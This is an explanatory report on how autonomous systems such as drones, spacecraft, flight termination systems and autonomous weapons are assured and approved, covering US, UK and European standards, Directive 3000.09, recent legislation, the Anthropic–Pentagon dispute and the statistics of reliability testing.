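An American military aircraft also needs airworthiness approval from the service that buys it. The process starts with MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a US Department of Defense handbook that covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The handbook is guidance and cannot serve as a requirement by itself. The service's airworthiness authority selects and adapts criteria from it for each aircraft, and the resulting list is the aircraft's certification basis.

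The criteria for software suit programs with a fixed set of states and expected outcomes. In *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (October 2022), the US Air Force told its programme offices that learned functions typically do not meet all of these criteria. The advisory does not forbid such functions, even in safety-critical roles, but it tells programmes to consult the airworthiness office early because they may need a special architecture and tailored criteria.

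This flexibility lets the Air Force approve a learned function before any general standard exists, which a civil applicant in Europe cannot yet do at the highest assurance levels. However, two programmes may receive different criteria for similar networks, so an outsider who hears that an aircraft is airworthy also needs to see the certification basis to know what the approval covers. Airworthiness also covers only part of what an aircraft does. An airworthy drone can fly without endangering people below, but its approval to fly is not evidence that it can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

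### The British alternative

Since 2005, the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056 has set goals and left suppliers to show how they meet them, rather than relying on a fixed list of tasks. The current requirements and a companion part with guidance on complying are both titled *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2023). The contractor presents a safety case, which Ministry guidance says is partly meant to document that every identified risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, that means reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

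The contractor could argue that the learned thruster controller cannot drive the craft into the station because a small, conventional program closes the fuel valve whenever the craft comes too close too fast. It would then need evidence about that program, the valve and the sensor they both depend on. Alternatively, it could argue from 10,000 simulated approaches, but would then have to justify the simulator. Neither argument would require it to analyse a meaningless loop of code.

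The British standard's goal-based approach suits learned components better than a list of tasks designed for code, because it does not assume that someone wrote the software line by line. But it depends more on the skill of the people who judge the safety argument. MIL-STD-882E gives an inexperienced team specific tasks to follow. Under the British standard, a persuasive but weak case can succeed if the assessors do not understand machine learning, and two competent assessors may disagree about how many simulations are enough. When the goal-based edition appeared, safety engineers already expected suppliers and buyers to need new skills, and the hard cases at that time were commercial software packages. The UK Ministry of Defence has since added a policy on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, whose scope includes reinforcement learning in autonomous systems.

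### Crewed spacecraft

NASA sorts its software into classes A to F based on factors such as how far people rely on the software and how much NASA has invested in it. Software for spacecraft that carry people belongs in class A, and lower classes have fewer requirements. A separate standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, covers software assurance and safety, and engineers use it to decide which components are safety-critical.

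NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to be able to perform its life-preserving functions without relying on Earth. To meet this rule, its guidance calls for backup systems, onboard monitoring that triggers a response to faults, and simulations that include the flight operations team. Independent reviewers check the result. Tests of safety-critical components must achieve complete modified condition/decision coverage, which is also required for level A airliner software. Otherwise, the developers must explain why they cannot achieve it or why the remaining risk does not justify the cost.

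Other NASA rules prohibit any single software event from setting off an identified hazard and require the software to be able to put the system into a safe state. Under the first rule, the thruster software would need at least one further condition to be met before a firing command could reach the valve.

NASA also requires that the crew be able to override automation, provided that the override would not cause a catastrophe. A crewed spacecraft must therefore be able to operate without human help while still letting the crew intervene, and these requirements can conflict. For example, an astronaut might try to cancel an escape that the software has begun from a failing rocket, so the designers must decide in advance when to allow the cancellation.

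A neural network easily reaches complete coverage here too. It also stays within NASA's complexity limit for safety-critical code, which restricts the number of separate paths through a component, because all the network's complexity is in its weights. NASA's rules on hazards and safe states remain useful because engineers can apply them to the equipment around the network without understanding the network itself.

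### European levels of spacecraft autonomy

European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a body that space agencies and industry run together. Its standard on operating spacecraft, ECSS-E-ST-70-11, defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission:

| Level | How the spacecraft operates |
|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers on the ground command it directly, and onboard software takes only limited safety actions |
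| E2 | It carries out a schedule that controllers prepared and loaded beforehand |
| E3 | It responds to events by running prepared procedures |
| E4 | Controllers give it goals, and it plans and replans how to reach them |

The standard has separate levels for handling failures. At F1, the spacecraft puts itself into safe mode. At F2, it recovers and resumes the mission.

These levels measure how much the onboard software decides, whereas the American categories measure how far anyone can stop it, so the same software can rank very differently on the two scales. A Mars lander mostly follows prepared procedures, which suggests E3, but no controller can intervene during its seven-minute descent, so its software would be in the most severe American category. A planning program that reorders a satellite's photographs could reach E4 without endangering anyone. A higher E level does not automatically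 require stricter development work. ECSS sets how strict that work must be through four software criticality categories, A to D, which depend on the consequences of failure. Loss of life is in the most severe group of consequences, and loss of the mission alone is one step lower.

In 2024 ECSS published a handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, with advice on building, verifying and validating learned functions for spacecraft. It goes further than the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882E, but an ECSS handbook contains recommendations, so a customer who wants a supplier to follow them has to write them into the contract.

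Written guidance for autonomous systems is recent in other industries too. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2019 survey of developers and notes that guidelines and standards for building and checking such systems came out several years later. The standards of the time, such as DO-178C, were meant for complex, safety-critical systems that might have some automation. The team is now repeating the survey to see how development has changed.

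### Why most spacecraft never get a certificate

When an uncrewed spacecraft fails, the loss falls mainly on its owner. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), a paper from engineers at the Canadian company MDA Space, NASA and other organisations, predicts that the first robots at a future Moon base will work in isolation. But once robots work beside another company's equipment or near astronauts, a failure could also harm that company or the astronauts.

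Certification exists largely to protect third parties. American regulators therefore license a commercial satellite's launch, its radio frequencies and its plan for limiting debris, but no agency certifies that its flight software will work as intended. The owner makes that judgment, usually after a series of mission-assurance reviews. Independent engineers examine the design, tests and remaining risks and advise the owner, who can fly against their advice. NASA grades its uncrewed missions from A to D by how much risk it will tolerate, so a low-cost experiment gets less scrutiny than a flagship telescope. This freedom allowed NASA to send the Ingenuity helicopter to Mars with a commercial phone processor, as a demonstration whose failure would not have ended the rover's mission.

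Ground crews have also supervised every autonomous mission so far, and nearly all the designs allowed them to intervene, according to the lunar paper. Autonomy can therefore grow in stages. The Perseverance rover steered itself for 88 percent of its driving in its first year, but its controllers could review the results and change the plan between drives. Mission-assurance reviewers rarely have to approve a machine that nobody can correct, except during short phases such as landings.

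Autonomous spacecraft face more scrutiny when people are nearby. Europe's uncrewed Automated Transfer Vehicle flew five cargo missions to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2014. It docked by itself, and only the station's crew could override it during the approach. A separate safety computer on board could order an escape, and controllers made the first vehicle demonstrate that manoeuvre in orbit before it approached the station.

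The lunar engineers want a comparable route for surface robots, in which a machine gains independence in phases as it meets measured targets. They draw on a scale that Hobbs and colleagues proposed in 2023, which scores technical maturity and justified trust separately, each from 1 to 9. A high trust score combined with a low maturity score is a warning sign of overconfidence. The scale can organise a decision, but engineers still have to find the evidence for each score.

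### The rocket that may destroy itself

The automatic flight termination system is an autonomous function with formal approval to take an irreversible and violent action. It destroys a rocket, or shuts down its engines, if the rocket threatens people on the ground. Traditionally, a range safety officer watched the rocket's track and sent the destruct command by radio. The automatic system makes the decision on board, without an officer.

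An autonomous flight termination system calculates where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped at that moment, as range safety officers already did. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket that lost thrust 30 kilometres up, while climbing at 600 metres a second and moving out to sea at 500, would reach the surface about 160 seconds later and 80 kilometres further out. If its heading swings 10 degrees towards the coast, the predicted landing point moves about 14 kilometres sideways. Safety analysts draw limits on the map before launch. If one lies 12 kilometres to that side, the landing point has crossed it and the system ends the flight.

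If the system loses valid navigation data, it can wait no longer before acting than the rocket would take to become dangerous. Once the rocket has passed its last critical point, the system switches itself off. Analysts set all these limits for each flight and load them as data, so the tested decision program can stay the same from one launch to the next.

Flight termination hardware follows RCC 319, a standard from the Range Commanders Council, which represents the US test ranges. The standard requires redundancy, so that no single failure can prevent termination. A typical system has two sets of navigation sensors, computers, batteries and firing circuits, all independent of the rocket's guidance. Manufacturers test sample units under harsher vibration, shock and temperatures than they expect in flight, then test each unit that will fly. Where an uncontrolled rocket could cause the most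 harm, the FAA requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Proving that by trials alone would take about 3,000 firings without a failure, so engineers rely on redundancy and component tests.

In February 2017, SpaceX first flew a Falcon 9 with an automatic system authorised to destroy the rocket if it went off course. Earlier flights had carried the system without that authority. The several hundred Falcon launches since then are good evidence that the system rarely destroys a healthy rocket. They are weaker evidence that it would destroy a stray one, because flights that stay on course don't test this.

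Leaving the decision to people has also led to the loss of a rocket that was on course. In May 2017 safety officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron about four minutes after it left New Zealand, because ground equipment had stopped decoding its data. An onboard system would not have depended on data sent to the ground.

Approval was still slow. While NASA was certifying its own automatic unit, engineers found errors in the software. The errors were one reason Rocket Lab did not launch from Virginia until January 2023, three years after it opened its pad there.

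### Starship's delayed break-up

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas for the first time. Engines failed, the rocket lost steering and began to tumble, and the automatic system sent the command to destroy it. SpaceX reported that all the explosive charges fired as expected, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up. It was over the Gulf of Mexico and nobody was hurt.

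The decision rule and the detonators had worked. The error was the assumption that the charges would promptly break up such a large rocket. More work on the software would not have found it. SpaceX strengthened the system and requalified it before the next flight, in November. On that flight, a fire cut communication between the upper stage's flight computers, and its engines shut down early. The independent safety system detected a rule violation and destroyed the stage.

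Falling debris can be a hazard even after a successful termination. In January 2025, another Starship upper stage broke up after its safety system fired. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners diverted. Destroying a rocket limits where the debris lands, but someone still has to keep that area clear.

The conditions that made approval possible are uncommon. The safety officer's job already consisted largely of applying written limits, so engineers could put those limits into code and compare the two. The system needs only a few measurements and doesn't have to recognise anything in a picture. It operates for minutes, along a planned route, with the public moved away. Above all, there is only one action to take once a limit is broken, and a mistaken firing usually means the owner loses a rocket, while a missed firing could kill bystanders. A crewed launch is harder because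 the capsule has to escape first, so NASA requires a delay before the explosion.

No single action is always safe for a drone over a city, and blowing it up would drop wreckage on the people below. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System (FSS) for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operation* (2008) examined alternatives for drones that had flown beyond the reach of ground transmitters, such as restarting the flight computer, sending a new route or changing altitude. The right choice depends on the emergency, so a system that chose between them would need far more evidence than one that only decides whether a rocket has crossed a boundary.

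| Standard | What it assumes about a human | What it says about learned components |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | A person or an independent mechanism may be able to step in, and the control category records how far | Nothing specific; AI guidance exists only outside the standard |
| MIL-HDBK-516C | Depends on the aircraft, crewed or uncrewed | Learned functions typically miss some software criteria, according to the Air Force, so programmes tailor them |
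| Defence Standard 00-056 | Whatever role the contractor can justify in the safety case | Prescribes no fixed method; the contractor must supply the argument and evidence |
| NASA human-rating and software rules | Earth may be out of contact and the crew incapacitated, but an available crew can usually override | The coverage rule applies, though a network can satisfy it without showing that it behaves safely |
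| ECSS standards | Ground control ranges from direct commands at E1 to setting goals at E4 | A separate handbook gives advice, which binds a supplier only through a contract |
| RCC 319 and FAA launch rules | People set the limits before launch, and nobody need act during flight | Approved systems apply limits that people wrote, with no learned decision-maker |

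## What must be shown before an autonomous weapon is approved

An American weapon that chooses its own targets needs a separate approval, on top of the safety work under MIL-STD-882E. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, sets out who must approve the weapon and what its developers must show them first. The current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal order to the armed services, not a law, and it bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, made that point to reporters just before its release, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

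### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

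A Ukrainian drone whose pilot confirms the target before the software takes over would be semi-autonomous under these definitions. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would be autonomous, if Ukrainian investigators are right that its software chose the final target. Some weapons, such as the Patriot air defence system, can work either way. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, points out in his commentary *Noteworthy* (2023) that a weapon with any autonomous mode no longer counts as semi-autonomous.

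Weapons in every category must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment beforehand, by deciding where a weapon may search, for how long, and for which targets.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people inside the Pentagon have misread it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who said in 2021 that policy required a human within the decision cycle, and calls him "simply wrong". Five years later, a defence official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

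### What the tests have to show

Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who take practical countermeasures. The testers need an opposing team that can jam the communications link, put out decoys and change tactics once it sees what works, not just a few tanks parked in an open field. They must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

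The directive sets no pass mark. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre rightly calls the new wording softer, but no test programme could have met the old standard. Under the new text, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The Pentagon's research chief is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures for them. Two groups of reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either misreading the directive.

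A weapon must also complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The 2012 directive limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon may no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the current directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could comply with a limit of 5 square kilometres or 5,000.

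The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to be designed so that, if communications failed, it could attack only targets an operator had already selected. The 2023 version omits this explicit requirement. The practical effect may be small, because a drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and therefore normally needs senior review. But engineers now have to derive the rule from the definitions before they can test against it.

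Changes to a weapon after its first operational tests can require new tests. Testers describe a weapon as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, with a table of the permitted moves between them. A new state needs its own tests, and a change to the table may mean testing the whole system again. This works well for conventional software, but retraining a neural network can change which vehicles the weapon tracks without altering any state or permitted move. The directive requires appropriate tests after any change, including retraining, but its detailed triggers could easily miss retraining.

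Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour, although every quick correction creates a version that nobody has fully tested.

### A tank formation that scatters

Suppose an operator picks out a formation of twelve tanks on a surveillance picture and launches twenty small drones from 20 kilometres away. At launch, the attack is semi-autonomous, because the directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. The drones fly at 60 kilometres an hour and take 20 minutes to arrive. In that time, the tanks drive off in different directions at 30 kilometres an hour, so each could be up to 10 kilometres from where it started, anywhere within an area of about 314 square kilometres.

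If a surveillance aircraft has followed all twelve tanks and keeps sending their positions, the drones can still attack the vehicles the operator chose. The tanks are no longer in formation, but the definition does not obviously require a group to stay together.

If the drones lose track of the tanks an operator selected and search for any tank of the same model, the attack is no longer semi-autonomous. The directive states that a particular model of tank is not a specific target group. A drone might find another unit's tank, which no operator has seen, and the software would then be selecting the target.

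The difficult case is a drone that finds four tanks of the right model 3 kilometres from where the formation was. The tanks probably belong to that formation. The directive counts a homing weapon as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that its sensor will find only the selected targets. That reasonably describes a missile that switches on its sensor seconds from a ship in open water, but it is hard to apply to a drone searching 314 square kilometres with perhaps another tank battalion nearby.

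The limits on time and area apply in any case. If the commander allowed a search within 3 kilometres of the original position, the drones may cover about 28 square kilometres, or 9 percent of the area where the tanks could be. Drones that find nothing there must give up or, if jamming has not cut the link, ask the operator.

A reviewer should want evidence that a drone can detect when it has lost the tank formation it was sent to attack, that it can abort without a signal from anyone, and that it won't attack a similar tank instead. A trial with stationary tanks would provide none of this evidence.

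### Two reviews, several exemptions and a waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
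|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the interface, training and doctrine have confirmed it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within limits, or ends them or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and planned use take it into account | No separate item |
| Testing | A plan exists | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and developers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough |
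| Changes in use | No separate item | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The gaps in the right-hand column are odd. Officials no longer have to verify separately before fielding that the weapon stays within its limits or protects bystanders, even though test results are available by then. The directive's general rules and the legal review still cover much of this, and a careful official would ask about both anyway.

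An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how many rounds of retraining would require a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they target equipment and not people. Equipment includes crewed aircraft, so people may still die. The 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons far from any soldier who could switch them off by hand. It also exempted supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed boats, whether or not the attack is sudden or massed. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog. All these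 exemptions assume that a supervisor can intervene in time.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. In 2012 all three reviewing officials had to request the waiver, but now any one of them can. The 2023 clause also omits the 2012 statement that a waiver could not cover the legal review. Another part of the directive still makes the services responsible for legal reviews, so the omission probably doesn't abolish them.

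### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, and some of the new policy may never become public.

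The memorandum gives some idea of what an update would have to contain. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Robustness" includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is hard to achieve with a learned component. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. On a literal reading, a drone that has lost its link is not controllable, unless an onboard monitor counts. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

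Some Democratic senators fear that the update will weaken human control. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. But he thought Congress could help by codifying the human role in decisions about force.

### Congress, the test office and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed requirements for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main ones. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would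 also have to run a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The repository might be the most useful of these for assurance, because near misses are far more common than disasters and the services have little reason to publicise them. The supervision rules would be hard to apply to a drone designed to finish its attack after jamming has cut the link. The committee did not oppose such weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argued that the proposals before Congress still left important gaps in protecting civilians.

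The Senate committee's draft is not law. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the part on research and testing has sections on the deputy directors of the operational test office, regional test hubs and autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats. No section heading in that part concerns the approval or supervision of autonomous weapons, but the Senate committee's rules could still appear elsewhere in the bill.

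The operational test office matters because it reports to the defence secretary, not to the service that wants the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves operational test plans for major programmes and directs retesting after changes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as intended.

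Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to buy and field drones faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The command needs authorisation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no law. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

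The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to permit a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems. An unofficial summary of the bill by PolicyRisk describes its commander as the main operational test authority for such systems. Specialist testers might well test these systems better and faster than general ones. But the commander would also be responsible for getting drones into service, and would probably weaken or drop tests that threatened the schedule.

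### British policy and legal review

The British equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 policy on dependable AI. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. For weapons that select targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

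Britain's JSP 936 covers a kind of system that the US Directive 3000.09 does not. Software that only recommends targets to a headquarters is probably not a weapon system under the directive, so it would not need senior review, even if tired officers approved nearly everything it suggested. JSP 936 applies to this software because it uses AI.

Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

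Lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can aim a weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For a rifle, they can answer from its design and ordinary accuracy tests, but for a weapon with a learned target recogniser they depend on the engineers' test data. Suppose a drone almost never mistakes a lorry for a tank in open desert, but mistakes one in 20 near towns. A lawyer could approve it for the desert and forbid its use near towns. If the engineers never tested it near a town, the lawyer has no basis for approving its use there.

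Article 36 leaves each government to judge its own weapons. It need not publish the result, and no outside body checks it.

### Whether review is enough

Supporters of the American approach argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon, that commanders remain responsible for what they use, and that armies have good reason to reject unreliable weapons, which endanger their own troops. A ban on all autonomous weapons could also cover the missile defences that protect ships from attacks too fast for a crew to handle. This is a good case for regulating by use instead of banning the whole category. It is less convincing about protecting bystanders, because an army at war may tolerate errors that harm other people.

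Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Campaigners for a treaty want binding limits that a government cannot waive or rewrite alone, and the directive's history partly supports their case. One revision dropped the lost-link rule, and Trump ordered the next with a single memorandum. Some also object to letting a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, and more testing can't resolve that objection.

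A treaty would be hard to verify because a software update could turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one without changing anything an inspector could see from outside. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes growing calls for regulation or a ban, but also the view that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

No treaty in force specifically limits autonomous weapons, and UN talks have moved slowly. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate other autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution supporting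 progress. The United States and Russia voted against it, and either can block an agreement in Geneva because the talks work by consensus.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a contract dispute in February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, but argued that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

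Officials replied that they had no plans for weapons without human involvement, but insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In their view, elected leaders and commanders should decide how the military fights, and a supplier should have no veto. The government did not claim that the models were reliable enough. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump's June memorandum applied the same principle more widely by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on.

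In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

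Both sides have a point. A commander can't rely on software that a supplier might withdraw during a war. But a supplier that knows how its product fails has evidence that any reviewer under Directive 3000.09 should want, and punishing one for speaking up may discourage others. The two sides also lacked a common vocabulary, since "fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's categories. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the existing definitions need updating because nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means.

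Amodei's argument is also narrower than the publicity suggested. It concerns large general-purpose models, whereas the target lock on an attack drone usually uses a small network trained for one task. Developers would have to test such a network to find out whether it recognises tanks more reliably than Claude does.

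## How much testing can prove: the statistics

Reviewers can use statistics to work out how many trials it would take to support a particular claim about an autonomous weapon, and the number is usually higher than people expect. But statistics can't settle how much confidence is "sufficient" to approve the weapon.

### What a run of clean trials shows

If a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 10 percent of the time would pass ten trials in a row about 35 percent of the time, so ten passes are weak evidence that a system fails less than 10 percent of the time.

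Engineers often ask for 95 percent confidence. They look for the failure probability at which a perfect run would be a 5 percent fluke, and reject anything higher:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

- **Eight clean trials.** Here p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31 percent. Hobbs and colleagues ran eight tests with real flight hardware before their satellite experiment. Even eight perfect results would have been compatible with a controller that fails almost one time in three. (The team used the tests to find faults, and eight can be plenty for that.)
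- **A claim of 99 percent success.** The smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.05 is 299.
- **One failure in a billion hours, the airliner benchmark.** This takes about three billion clean hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years.

To support a claim of 99 percent success, testers need 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one. To be likely to pass, a system must be much more reliable than the claim. A system that succeeds exactly 99 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it must fail no more than about once in 2,800 trials.

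### Why software is no exception

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied this reasoning to flight computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either right or wrong for any given input, but inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures do too. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would have to run it for about ten billion hours on average to see one failure. That would take 1.14 million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 running at once.

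Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating a program's reliability from its improvement as programmers fix bugs, but the testing would still take too long. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

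Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could finish in 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves almost no idle time to skip.

The last shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson had tested whether versions do fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

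Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one team's program is more likely to defeat another's. They also give a rule for an observer with no earlier evidence: after any period without failure, the system has an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds for the next thousand, but very little evidence about the next million.

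Littlewood and Strigini objected to demanding a tiny failure probability and then accepting evidence that cannot establish it. Both papers are sometimes cited for almost the opposite conclusion, that aviation's process standards are justified because nobody can measure such low failure rates anyway. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by never crediting safety software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, showing that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible.

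According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### What earlier evidence can add

The calculations so far leave out what developers know about the system before testing, which is usually a good deal. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a degree of belief, called a prior, and update it with the test results.

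Using a Bayesian prior can reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion may then depend mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone sees 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the system has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the person must have put the chance at 46 percent before the test began.

A full Bayesian calculation also needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can honestly supply one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements that an assessor can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the developers met their goal". It then considers every prior consistent with those statements and gives the least favourable conclusion.

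*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to make a car 100 times safer than that, and wants 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Belief before road testing that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
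|---|---|
| No prior used (classical method) | 275 million |
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |

(The 50 percent row applies their formula to a case they do not list.)

The last row is easiest to follow as odds. A 90 percent belief that the car meets the goal means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence means 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double the odds. A car that meets the goal has a 99 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. In the worst case the method allows, a car that misses the goal is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, and has a 47 percent chance of doing the same. A test without a death is therefore about twice as likely with a car that meets the goal, which is just enough to reach 95 percent confidence.

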